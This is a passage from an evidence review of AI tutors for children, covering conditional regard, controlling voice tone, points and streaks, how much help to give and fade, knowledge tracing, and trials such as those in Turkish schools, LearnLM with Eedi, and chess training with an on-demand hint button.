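*Conditional regard* means giving approval or affection when a child does what one wants, and withholding it when she doesn't. Many parents do this without thinking of it as pressure, since it can consist entirely of being nice when the child complies.

In a study published in 2004, Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Edward Deci asked 107 Israeli college students about conditional regard, meaning parental affection that depends on how the child behaves. Students whose parents' affection had depended on, for example, good marks or hiding fear tended to behave as their parents wanted. But they also felt an inner compulsion to do so, got only brief satisfaction from succeeding, and resented their parents more. Conditional regard may therefore seem effective to a parent who looks only at the child's behavior.

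In 2009 Roth and colleagues studied two kinds of conditional parental affection separately among Israeli ninth-graders. Teenagers whose parents withdrew affection after failure tended to resent them and disengage from schoolwork. Those who received extra affection after success felt internal pressure and worked mainly for grades. Parents' support for autonomy was associated with a sense of choice and more interest in the work itself.

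Those are correlations, and an anxious teenager may remember affection as more conditional than it was. An experiment by Brummelman and colleagues offers some support for the idea that conditions on affection matter. They had 247 pupils aged 11 to 15 write for a few minutes about an experience with other people. When report cards arrived three weeks later, pupils with poor grades felt less bad about themselves if they had written about people who accepted them unconditionally.

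A cartoon mascot that cries when a child misses a day of Spanish is a crude imitation of conditional regard, as is a tutor persona whose messages become warmer whenever she practises. Companion apps can also use guilt to keep a conversation going. Nobody seems to have tested whether software can produce the inner compulsion that Roth and Assor describe. The effect is probably weaker than when a mother does it, because a child needs her mother's affection far more than a mascot's, but the difference may be smaller for a six-year-old who believes that the mascot is sad.

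### The same sentence in a harsher voice

Speaking tutors, unlike text-based ones, can put pressure on a child through their tone of voice. *Do Preschoolers Respond Differently to Autonomy-Supportive and Controlling Prosody?* (Vrijders, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone on two samples of Dutch-speaking children aged four to six (N = 189 and N = 116). Each child made a paper puppet, Emma or Tuur, and acted out a story in which the puppet did something a parent disliked, such as drawing on the wall. The child then heard an actor speak the parent's lines twice, with a break in between, once in a gentle voice and once in a harsh one. Half the children heard the harsh voice first.

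After each recording, the children pointed to emojis to show how the puppet would feel. In both samples they judged the harsh version more pressuring (β = 0.08 and 0.18) and thought the puppet would be angrier and more afraid. In the second sample, the researchers also photographed the children as they imitated the puppet's face, and software detected slightly more anger and fear in the photos taken after the harsh voice. The harsh voice also seemed to leave the puppet less choice, but this was clear only in the first sample.

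Vrijders and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small and come from an exaggerated contrast between the two tones. The children spoke for a puppet and may have reported what it ought to feel. The study also had no neutral voice, so a gentle tone may help only because it isn't harsh. Still, on average, the harsh tone did not change how willing the children thought the puppet would be to cooperate, or how close it would want to be to its parent.

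The obvious conclusion for makers of speaking toys is to avoid a sharp voice, particularly when a toy repeats a request. The experiment is closer to this case than most parenting research because the children heard a recorded voice. However, they imagined it as a parent's, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with a synthetic voice or a toy.

Children's attention would be a poor guide for choosing an AI's voice, because they might attend most to a controlling one. Vrijders and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which infants of 9 to 12 months listened longer to controlling speech than to supportive speech.

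A gentle voice can also hide pressure, as in the softly spoken threats that Laurin and Joussemet describe. In the second sample, some children heard controlling sentences and others heard supportive ones, and the effect of tone did not detectably differ between the two groups. A parent listening from the next room would have to pay attention to the tutor's words, which is harder than noticing a pleasant tone.

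### Points, streaks and reminders

The largest experiments on points with children come from *Refraction*, a fractions game without a chatbot. In 2014 Eleanor O'Rourke and colleagues reported a trial with about 15,000 children. One version of the game gave "brain points" for effort, new strategies and gradual progress, while the ordinary version gave points for finishing levels. Children with brain points played longer. In a follow-up with 25,000 children, published in 2016, points awarded at random did not help, which suggests that the children were responding to the information in the points. Animations explaining that the brain grows with practice caused many children to quit.

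These trials measured persistence while points were still on offer, whereas the felt-tip experiment measured interest after the reward had ended. One can easily rise while the other falls. A streak might get a boy to open his reading app 200 days running but also leave him less likely to pick up a book on holiday, and the company's usage figures would show only the first effect.

Evidence on badges for minors is more limited. Samuel Abramovich and colleagues studied American middle-school pupils who earned badges in a maths tutoring program, and reported in 2013 that changes in motivation varied with the type of badge and the pupil's prior knowledge. The study had no comparison group without badges. Among older students, Michael Hanus and Jesse Fox found in 2015 that a university course with badges and a leaderboard left students less motivated than the same course without them. Bardach and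 Murayama cite other studies that found gains from points and team leaderboards, and they point out that researchers usually test several game features at once. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of badges.

The most relevant experiments on streaks involve adults. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch showed in 2023 that people were less likely to continue an activity when an app drew attention to a broken streak than when it showed an intact one. This fits overjustification quite well. Someone who has come to practise Spanish for the sake of the number loses something that matters to her when it returns to zero, even though her Spanish is no worse. Allowing missed days would reduce that loss, but the child would still be practising for the number.

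There is hardly any evidence on how reminders affect a child's own motivation. In 2020 Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles of Duolingo, the language app, described an algorithm that chooses the wording of each practice reminder. It raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Those figures cover users of all ages and don't show whether people wanted to come back. In a 1976 experiment by Teresa Amabile and colleagues, students who had worked on word games to a deadline were less interested in the games afterwards, and a nagging reminder could plausibly have the same effect. A reminder that a child sets for herself, at a time she picked, is different because it helps her do what she has already decided to do.

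No published experiment appears to have tested whether minors still choose to study a subject after an AI tutor stops giving them points or streaks. The case against these rewards therefore rests on older research without AI. A developer could run the missing experiment cheaply by switching off the points for a random half of pupils after a term, offering everyone optional puzzles, and comparing how many each group does.

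## How much help an AI tutor should give, and when it should withdraw it

A child who wants to learn fractions can still get too much or too little help. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, named this problem the *assistance dilemma*. Help saves the child time and confusion, but she loses the chance to practise whatever it covered. Without help, she gets that practice but may spend twenty minutes rehearsing a wrong method, or give up. Koedinger and Aleven reviewed experiments with their own software and concluded that the right balance was still an open problem.

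The same trade-off shows up in hints written by language models. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) had 18 models write chains of hints for science questions, from slight to explicit. They found that hints that did more to narrow down the answer also tended to give more of it away. They then tried the best model's hints on 41 recent graduates, who answered about 22% more questions with hints than without, though they rated only about 27% of the hints as informative.

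### When a tutor should simply explain

A tutor that never gives answers is little use to a child who doesn't know the first step. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper published experiments in which some pupils solved algebra problems while others studied worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. The pupils who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Sweller argued that a novice searching for a solution has to keep so much in mind that she has little attention left for learning the method. As pupils improve, the advantage of worked examples shrinks, and in some experiments it reverses, presumably because reading an explanation of something you already know takes time away from practice.

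There is also decent evidence for delaying help. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur pooled 53 studies in 2021 and found that students who tried a problem before getting the explanation learned more, on average, than students who got the explanation first (g = 0.36, about a third of a standard deviation). But for pupils in the second to fifth grades, the effects favoured explaining first. So a 15-year-old may gain from struggling with a new kind of problem for a while, but the ten-year-old with the fractions is probably better off seeing one solved. All the students eventually got a full explanation, so these studies don't support a tutor that never explains.

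Some experiments with chatbots have had similar results. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes a trial in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Some immediately saw the right answer with an explanation, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The students who saw the answer immediately did better on the test afterwards, but those who worked through the hints felt more encouraged and more independent. This is a good reason not to judge a tutor by how independent its users feel.

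But explanations help more than answers alone. In another trial in the review, with 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, a chatbot that explained its reasoning step by step improved performance more than one that gave only the solution. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human tutors and reports that explanations work best when students put them into their own words. An AI tutor could therefore show the ten-year-old a solution and then ask her why it divides by three.

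### Raising and lowering help one level at a time

According to Vanacore and colleagues, expert human tutors tend to start with subtle cues and move to demonstrations when the student is stuck. David Wood, one of the psychologists behind the pyramid study that introduced scaffolding, had turned this into a rule by 1978. The tutor gives a little more help when a child fails and a little less when she succeeds. Wood called such help *contingent* because it depends on what the child has just done. With Heather Wood and David Middleton, he had a tutor teach three- and four-year-olds to build the pyramid, using one of four teaching styles with each child. The children taught contingently were best at building it alone afterwards.

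A tutor for fractions could use six levels:

| Level | Help | For "three quarters of a number is 18" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The child works alone |
| 1 | General prompt | "What do you know, and what are you trying to find?" |
| 2 | Pointer to what matters | "Is 18 the whole number or part of it?" |
| 3 | Next step, for the child to do | "18 is three of the quarters. How big is one quarter?" |
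| 4 | Next step, already done | "One quarter is 18 ÷ 3 = 6. What are four quarters?" |
| 5 | Full demonstration | "One quarter is 18 ÷ 3 = 6, so the number is 4 × 6 = 24. Check: three quarters of 24 is 18." |

Suppose the girl who got 13.5 starts at level 1 and answers that she has to multiply 18 by three quarters. That is a failure, so the tutor moves to level 2. She wrongly says 18 is the whole number, so it moves to level 3, and she works out that one quarter is 6. The tutor then drops back to level 2 for the rest of the problem and asks, "You have one quarter. How many of those make the whole number?" She gets 24.

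The next problem is "two thirds of a number is 14", and the tutor gives her only a general prompt. She finds 21. For "five sixths of a number is 35", the tutor says nothing and she finds 42. If she had got that one wrong, the tutor would have gone back to the general prompt rather than lecturing her. The tutor uses the same rule to add and withdraw help, so it needs no separate timetable for fading here.

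A complete beginner should start at level 5 and work down, because four unhelpful prompts in a row would only annoy her. In 2010 Ron Salden and colleagues tested something close to this in two experiments with a geometry tutor. One version replaced worked examples with problems on a fixed schedule, and another replaced them based on how well each pupil seemed to understand the examples. Pupils learned most from the adaptive version, less from the fixed schedule, and least from a tutor without worked examples.

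A child can exploit the rule by typing "idk" five times to get the answer. A developer can mostly prevent this by having the tutor demonstrate the full solution to a similar problem, such as "three quarters of a number is 27", and leave the child to solve her own.

A tutor can also adjust help too often. In a 2015 study of 30 teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Dutch schools, Janneke van de Pol and colleagues reported that closely fitted help was better for achievement when pupils worked alone for long stretches between the teacher's visits, but less closely fitted help was better when the teacher came often. A chatbot can respond to every line a child types, so its developer may need to make it stay silent at times.

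### Estimating what a child can do alone

One right answer could be luck, and one wrong answer could be a typing error. Tutoring software therefore often keeps a running estimate of whether a child has a skill. The classic method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for a programming tutor. It treats a skill as something a child either has or lacks, and it uses four numbers:

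- The *prior* is the estimated chance that she already has the skill.
- The *slip rate* is the chance that a child who has the skill gets a problem wrong anyway.
- The *guess rate* is the chance that a child who lacks the skill gets a problem right.
- The *learning rate* is the chance that a child who lacks the skill picks it up while working on one problem.

Developers normally estimate these parameters from the answers of many pupils. The values here are only illustrative: a prior of 0.40, a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10.

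Imagine 100 children like the girl with the fractions. Forty have the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Sixty lack it, and 12 of them get the right answer anyway. Of the 48 children with right answers, 36 have the skill, so a right answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 36/48, or 0.75. A tenth of the remaining 0.25 then learn the skill from the problem, which brings the estimate to 0.775. In symbols, with prior *p*, slip rate *s*, guess rate *g* and learning rate *t*:

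after a right answer: *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after allowing for learning: new estimate = *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*

Now suppose the tutor gives a strong hint before the children answer, such as level 4 in the table. A child who lacks the skill can get from "one quarter is 6" to 24 by multiplying, so the guess rate might rise to 0.60. As before, 36 children who have the skill answer correctly, but so do 36 of the 60 who lack it. A right answer therefore raises the estimate only to 0.50, or 0.55 after allowing for learning.

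The difference grows if the child keeps succeeding:

| Right answers in a row | Estimate, no help | Estimate, strong hint every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.79 |

Tutors of this kind commonly treat a 0.95 probability that a child has the skill as mastery. With these numbers, a child reaches that threshold on her third unaided success but needs seven successes if she gets strong hints. Three hinted successes provide about as much evidence as one unaided success. If the software counted hinted successes as unaided, it would estimate her probability at 0.989 after three of them and stop helping, even though there is still about a one in five chance that she lacks the skill.

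A correct answer given with help is weak evidence that a child has the skill, because help lets children who lack it answer correctly too. If the tutor shows the whole solution, any child can copy it, so a correct answer is no evidence at all. The estimate would still rise slightly, to 0.46, but only because the model assumes that each problem teaches some children the skill.

The tutor can still lower help after each success, even though most of those successes are assisted, because lowering it by one level carries little risk. If the tutor has misjudged the pupil, she fails the next step and the help returns. Deciding that she has mastered fractions and no longer needs checking is much riskier, and it should wait until she has solved fresh problems at level 0. Some of those problems should come on a later day, because the standard version of knowledge tracing assumes that nobody forgets.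 Older tutors took the crude but safe approach of counting only a pupil's first attempt at each step and treating a request for a hint as a wrong answer.

Many chatbot tutors do none of this. Vanacore and colleagues point out that they often rely on a language model's default behaviour plus a well-written prompt, and argue that developers should keep knowledge tracing from the older systems. Knowledge tracing is harder in open conversation, where the software has to work out which skill a student's sentence shows and how much of the answer the tutor's previous reply gave away.

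### Turkish pupils with GPT-4

The best-known trial of AI tutoring in schools shows how much students' performance with AI can differ from their performance without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey during four 90-minute maths sessions in one semester. Some students practised with an interface like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a guided version, whose prompt included hints from teachers and an instruction not to give solutions. A control group practised without AI.

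During practice, students using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using the guided one scored 127% higher. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used the guided one scored about the same.

Students who used the guided tutor's hints earned high practice grades, but they learned only about as much as they would have with their usual materials. The guided tutor avoided the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot, which Bastani and colleagues found students used as a "crutch". That finding fits the loss of practice that Koedinger and Aleven describe.

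The 17% gap is smaller than it sounds because it is a percentage of a grade. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the gap as 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 42nd percentile of the control group. The exams came right after practice, so nobody knows how long the harm lasted.

The trial does not show that withholding answers made the difference, because the guided version also had the teachers' material. Without that material, GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong, so some students with the ordinary chatbot were studying mistakes. The trial took place in 2023, and it is dated as evidence about current models, which are much better at maths. A newer chatbot would give students better explanations, but it would also give them reliably correct answers to copy. Students would still be tempted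 to copy, and adults in Liu's fractions experiments also did worse after losing access to GPT-5.

A general chatbot does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it a week later. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for explanations, and only 9% of the AI users relied on it mainly to do the work. The students knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on their performance, whereas a 15-year-old with a worksheet due the next day has different incentives.

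The results are less encouraging for pupils that age. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts by using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. GPT-3.5 is even older than GPT-4, but a better model seems unlikely to remove the benefit of taking notes yourself.

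### A supervised tutor in five British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial of a more carefully designed tutor. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. The seven-week trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

Eedi divides maths into short units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then let her try again. It gave 91 pupils a pre-written hint specific to their mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each session to either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

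| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is more informative because pupils answered that question, on a new topic, before getting any help with it. In the first row, a pupil with no idea could get the question right a third of the time just by avoiding her first answer. The second row's gap of 5.5 percentage points between LearnLM and the human tutors is promising but uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. LearnLM's advantage over the pre-written hints is much clearer.

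The result is due to both the AI and its supervisors. Seventeen experienced teachers read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% with at most a change of one or two characters, and a later check found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. LearnLM was less good at judging when to stop. The most common reason for editing, behind 44.3% of the changes, was to adjust the pace so that pupils wouldn't get exasperated. One tutor described LearnLM trying to explore further why an answer was right when the child already had the answer and wanted to leave.

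The human tutors did much of the withdrawing of help, so the trial can't show how well LearnLM would do it alone. It also can't show whether pupils became more independent over time, because nobody retested them after, say, a month without tutoring. Each pupil in the tutoring group could get LearnLM in one session and a human in the next, so any lasting effects of the two would be mixed together. The tutors also said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, which they may then have used in their own sessions. Pupils were offered help again whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong.

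LearnLM could not have gradually reduced its help from week to week, because its prompt contained nothing about a pupil's earlier sessions. A human tutor who has explained the same thing to a pupil twice can decide to let them struggle a bit the third time.

### The school trials of 2026

School trials have since become larger. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo over two school years in a Tennessee district. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor called Numi in a shorter experiment in the same district. Walker and colleagues summarise two large trials in other countries.

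| Trial | Pupils | Compared with | Effect on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in maths, 18 US middle schools | Usual remedial maths | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Numi, Oreopoulos and colleagues | 6,997 US pupils in grades 6–8 | Same software without AI | No significant overall gain after a week |
| Gemini Guided Learning, in Walker and colleagues | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Standard maths lessons | +0.26 SD after eight weeks |
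| Python tutor, in Walker and colleagues | 770 Taiwanese high-school students | Same tutor, fixed order of problems | +0.15 SD after five months |

(SD means standard deviations.)

Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The Tennessee trial found a real but small gain, and Oreopoulos and Low note that this is about what they would expect from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. The typical pupil sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, so the trial provides little evidence of how well Khanmigo's hints teach children who use them.

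The Numi experiment better isolates the effect of the AI, because every pupil used the same practice software. After a mistake, pupils without the AI tutor could look at the solution, while those with it got guidance on the mistake itself. In an example from FutureEd, an education think tank at Georgetown University, Numi prompts a pupil working on 8¼ ÷ 3¾ to pick a step to review in more detail.

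After a mistake, pupils with Numi were more likely to get their next attempt right. But the guidance took time, so they got through fewer questions, and a week later they had no overall advantage. This trade-off between help on each question and total practice is very close to the assistance dilemma.

Oreopoulos and colleagues also varied the rule for moving on. Some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly to move on, and a mistake reset the count. Under that rule, the AI tutor did improve later performance on one of the questions that tested practised material, though not on the broader test. A pupil who has to get the next few questions right has more reason to pay attention to an explanation. But one good result among several measures is weak evidence, and three correct answers in a row are a fairly weak test of mastery if the tutor has been helping.

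The effect in Sierra Leone is much larger, but Gemini wasn't the only change to the lessons. Teachers built Gemini into half of their maths lessons, set the objectives, had pupils work in pairs and led class discussions. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the new way of teaching. Pupils who were already stronger in maths gained more, which is a worry if the aim is to help those who are behind.

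An earlier trial in Ghana has a similar problem, because some of the pupils' gain may come from an extra hour of maths a week. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) describes how pupils in five schools used Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, for two half-hour study periods a week, while pupils in six other schools did not. Oreopoulos and Low put the gain at about 0.36 standard deviations.

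In the Taiwanese trial, both groups used the same GPT-4o tutor, and the only difference was how the software chose the next problem. One version always went from easy to hard, while the other used each student's behaviour to choose problems she was ready for. The second group did better on a final exam without AI. Choosing the right problem may therefore matter about as much as choosing the right hint, and it leaves all the work to the student. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, notes that these students had volunteered for an optional course and many were highly motivated, so the method might not work as well with children who are struggling.

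Trials with university students and other adults have found effects in opposite directions. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a trial with 7,200 students, AI tools that lecturers designed for their own courses improved results on supervised exams. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a trial with 2,379 undergraduates, access to a course tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a similar contrast between an AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils and an assistant that hurt college students' grades.

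Model capability no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors in the summer of 2026 on preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent learning gains, but the students were adults. No published school trial appears to have randomly assigned children to an AI tutor that fades its help or to one that keeps giving it, so the best evidence for fading with minors still comes from studies that used wooden pyramids and geometry software.

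## Whether the child or the system should decide when help comes

Rules for raising and lowering help, like the six levels for the fraction problem, usually assume that the tutor applies them. The girl could also decide for herself when she wants a hint. If the tutor rations help, it protects her practice, but it overrules her several times an evening and gives her no experience of judging when she needs help. If it always does what she asks, she may take so much help that she can't manage without it. (Whether anyone has the right to overrule her is a separate, moral question.)

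### Asking for help as part of learning

Psychologists describe *self-regulated learning*, self-regulation applied to studying, as a cycle. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the best-known version, by Barry Zimmerman, in *Investigating Self-regulated Learning Sequences within a Generative AI-based Intelligent Tutoring System*. In the first phase, forethought, a learner works out what the task requires, sets a goal and makes a plan. In the second, performance, she does the work and monitors her progress. In the third, reflection, she judges the result and what caused it, which affects how she approaches the next task.

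The girl with the fractions planned badly, because she multiplied without asking what 18 stood for. But she monitored well, since she noticed that 13.5 looked wrong. To reflect, she would have to work out why multiplying had failed, and she has little reason to do that if a chatbot has just given her the answer, 24.

Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* that asking for help is one of the skills in this cycle. In the 1980s the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, who introduced the distinction between instrumental and executive help-seeking, broke this skill into steps. A child has to notice that she needs help, decide to ask, choose whom to ask, get the help, and judge what comes back. A chatbot makes the middle steps very easy, but she can then skip noticing whether she needs help and judging the answer.

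*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites earlier research finding that executive help, such as asking for the answer, makes a task easier to finish but tends to go with poorer learning later. This may be partly because pupils who are already struggling ask for answers more. Some children instead avoid help they need. In the Tennessee trial, the typical pupil seldom messaged Khanmigo even after a mistake, so leaving the decision to the child can result in too little help as well as too much.

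### What German students wanted and what they typed

In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) studied how teenagers manage this cycle with a chatbot. The researchers, from the University of Tübingen, had 98 students aged 14 and 15 prepare for a maths exam with a tutor based on Mistral Large, a language model from a French company. Before the chat, students chose from a list of eight goals. They then had to send at least six relevant messages.

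Most wanted help that left them some of the work. Step-by-step examples were the most popular goal (82.9%), followed by tips and strategies (80.3%), and 69.7% wanted the AI to check their understanding. Only 11.8% wanted just the final solutions, though 36.8% wanted to finish as quickly as possible.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorted the students' 808 messages by purpose. On average, students used 72.9% of their messages to ask for help, 18.1% to plan the work, 5.7% to monitor their own understanding (for example, by saying what was still unclear), and 3.4% to evaluate the tutor's reply. About three quarters of the help requests were instrumental. At least half of the students never asked the tutor to check anything, although most had said they wanted this.

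Students' stated goals seldom predicted the kind of help they requested. The exception was students who chose final solutions as their goal. Of their requests, 46.4% were executive, compared with 19.2% for the other students. This result is fragile because the percentages imply that only 76 students answered the question about goals and only nine of them chose final solutions.

The students' average score fell from 67.5% before the chat to 56.9% afterwards (p = .014). This doesn't show that the tutor made them worse at maths, because there was no control group to show how students would have done after an ordinary lesson. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, since the first had three questions on linear and quadratic problems and the second covered mathematical modelling (turning a real situation into equations).

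The figures for monitoring and evaluation are provisional too, because the researchers had not finished checking the AI's coding against human judgement. They also cover only what students typed. A girl who reads an explanation, realises that she hasn't followed it and types "why do you divide?" has monitored her understanding, but the AI could easily code her message as a request.

Even so, a tutor that relied on students to report what they hadn't understood would have gotten little information from these conversations. University students may not be much better at planning their use of AI. When Ibitoye and Popoola asked computing students for their most effective strategy with chatbots, only 3 of the 111 strategies the students mentioned involved setting a goal first.

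### Chess players with a button

The longest experiment with on-demand help is a 12-week trial that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported in 2025, with 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). All had trained for at least a year.

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all participants played against a computer set to their level. At critical positions, the app told them that there was an optimal move without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found it or explained what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move whenever they wanted.

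Players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players used the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. The gap between the two groups remained in tests some weeks after the training, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

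Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that alone would lower a 64% gain to about 49%, explaining a little under half of the gap. The rest presumably comes from what they did during the games. The loss was concentrated in requests for help on hard but manageable positions, while requests on trivial or very hard ones had little effect. Because players chose when to click, this pattern is weaker evidence than the overall result.

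The experiment's button let players choose when to get help, but it also showed them the best move before they had tried to find it, which the other players never got. The trial is therefore strong evidence against unlimited answers on request, but much weaker evidence against letting learners decide when to get a hint. To test control alone, researchers could program the app to show a second group the same number of moves at times the app selects.

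The players' views suggest that removing the button may not always restrict their autonomy. Many said that using it made training less rewarding, and one said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." When asked what they would prefer in future training, 40% of players with the button chose no tips at all, making it the most popular option. If autonomy means acting for reasons one accepts, a player who keeps clicking against her own judgement may be more autonomous without the button, provided she agrees to its removal.

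Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger players lost no less than beginners. This matters for tutors that would give more control to children who get more answers right, because a child who is good at fractions can still press the button too often.

### Physics help that arrived the next day

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese high school that come closer to comparing types of control. Both ran on paper because the school banned smart devices in classrooms. In the first, the system chose the help, giving students physics problems they had previously got wrong along with AI-written hints. In the second, one group could say which problems they were stuck on and whether they wanted a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice. Another group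 could only name the problem, and the system chose the type of help. The help came the next day.

Each experiment lasted five weeks and had a control group. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with asterisks for statistically significant ones. "Self-direction" is a score from questionnaires about managing one's own learning, and the experiments used different questionnaires.

| Who chose the help | Strongest third: exam | Strongest third: self-direction | Weakest third: exam | Weakest third: self-direction |
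|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | +0.11 | −0.48* | +0.67* | −0.31 |
| Student | +0.38* | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.38* |
| Student named the problem, system chose the help | +0.31 | +0.20 | −0.02 | Not significant |

When the system chose the timing of help, the weakest students gained on the exam, while the strongest showed no detectable gain and reported managing their own learning less. When students chose, the strongest did better on the exam, but the weakest reported less self-direction. These results fit the idea that weaker students need more structure and stronger ones can use more freedom.

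The pattern is only suggestive, though. In the first experiment, each third of the class was split into three groups of just 10 to 17 students. In the second, only about half of the students offered help used it. Full student control improved the strongest students' exam results barely more than shared control did (0.38 against 0.31), although only the first effect was statistically significant. AI also can't fully explain why self-direction fell among strong students in the first experiment, because it fell further (−0.97) in a group that got ordinary workbook answers without AI hints.

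The strong physics students made good use of control over when to get help, but the strong chess players did not. This may be because the physics hints came a day late and left out the final answer, so students couldn't use them to get past a hard problem quickly.

Experiments with older tutoring software also had mixed results. School pupils using one maths program learned more when they had to ask for hints than when the program gave hints automatically. But students using a logic tutor did better, and finished about 20% faster, when it offered hints at steps where it predicted they would waste effort. A tutor that interrupts probably needs to be good at predicting when a student is stuck.

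### How children get round a tutor

A child can get around a tutor's restrictions without breaking any rule. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues described pupils who "gamed" a maths tutor by clicking quickly through its hints until the last one gave the answer, or by trying one answer after another. Pupils who often did this learned less than the others.

Students can now use a different product even more easily. The study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 guides students with questions, but at launch they could switch it off mid-conversation. A school can block other chatbots during a lesson but has little control over a phone at home.

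Pupils can stop using a tutor that won't give answers, which limits how much a developer can achieve by making it stricter. If a quarter of them leave, those who remain may well be the ones who wanted to learn anyway. The tutor's records would then show better learning even if no child had learned more. To measure the effect of strictness, a trial has to test everyone who was offered the tutor, including those who stopped using it.

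### Sharing the decision

Several designs give learners some control without giving them unlimited answers. The simplest is to ask for an attempt before giving help. In Dai's first experiment, students got the problems, the hints and the answers in three separate booklets and were told to open them in that order. A chatbot could enforce the order, but it should accept almost any honest attempt, including "I don't know whether 18 is the whole number," because a child who can't start the problem can't offer more than that.

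A tutor can also require learners to review something but let them choose what. In *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame*, novices who had to pick at least two moves to study again did better during the learning phase than novices who could pick as many or as few as they liked. A maths tutor could similarly have a child choose two problems to go over before she finishes.

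Another option is to make help a little less convenient. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second wait or a limit on requests, though the chess trial tested neither. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested a similar idea by varying the cost of asking an AI for help among 75 people solving logic puzzles. People asked less when help cost more. Their later speed without AI rose by 1.32 correct objects a minute after cheap help, 1.66 after expensive help and 1.95 after no AI. This order fits the idea that making help less convenient protects learning, but with so few people, even the largest gap, between cheap help and no AI, could be due to chance.

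The example of the chess players who would have chosen no tips suggests letting learners set the rule in advance. A boy might tell his tutor to hold back answers until he has tried twice. He should be able to change the rule, but perhaps the change should take effect only the next day, because a setting he can undo when he gets frustrated adds little to his own willpower. Since he has accepted the reason for this restriction, it is easier to reconcile with his autonomy than a rule the company set.

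When a tutor holds back an answer, it can give a reason the child can recognise, such as "You wanted to be able to do these alone in Friday's test, so try the next step and then I'll show you mine." In the painting experiment, limits that came with a reason did not reduce children's interest, which suggests that explaining would work better than a bare refusal. No published trial seems to have compared the two in an AI tutor for children.

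### HelpCoach

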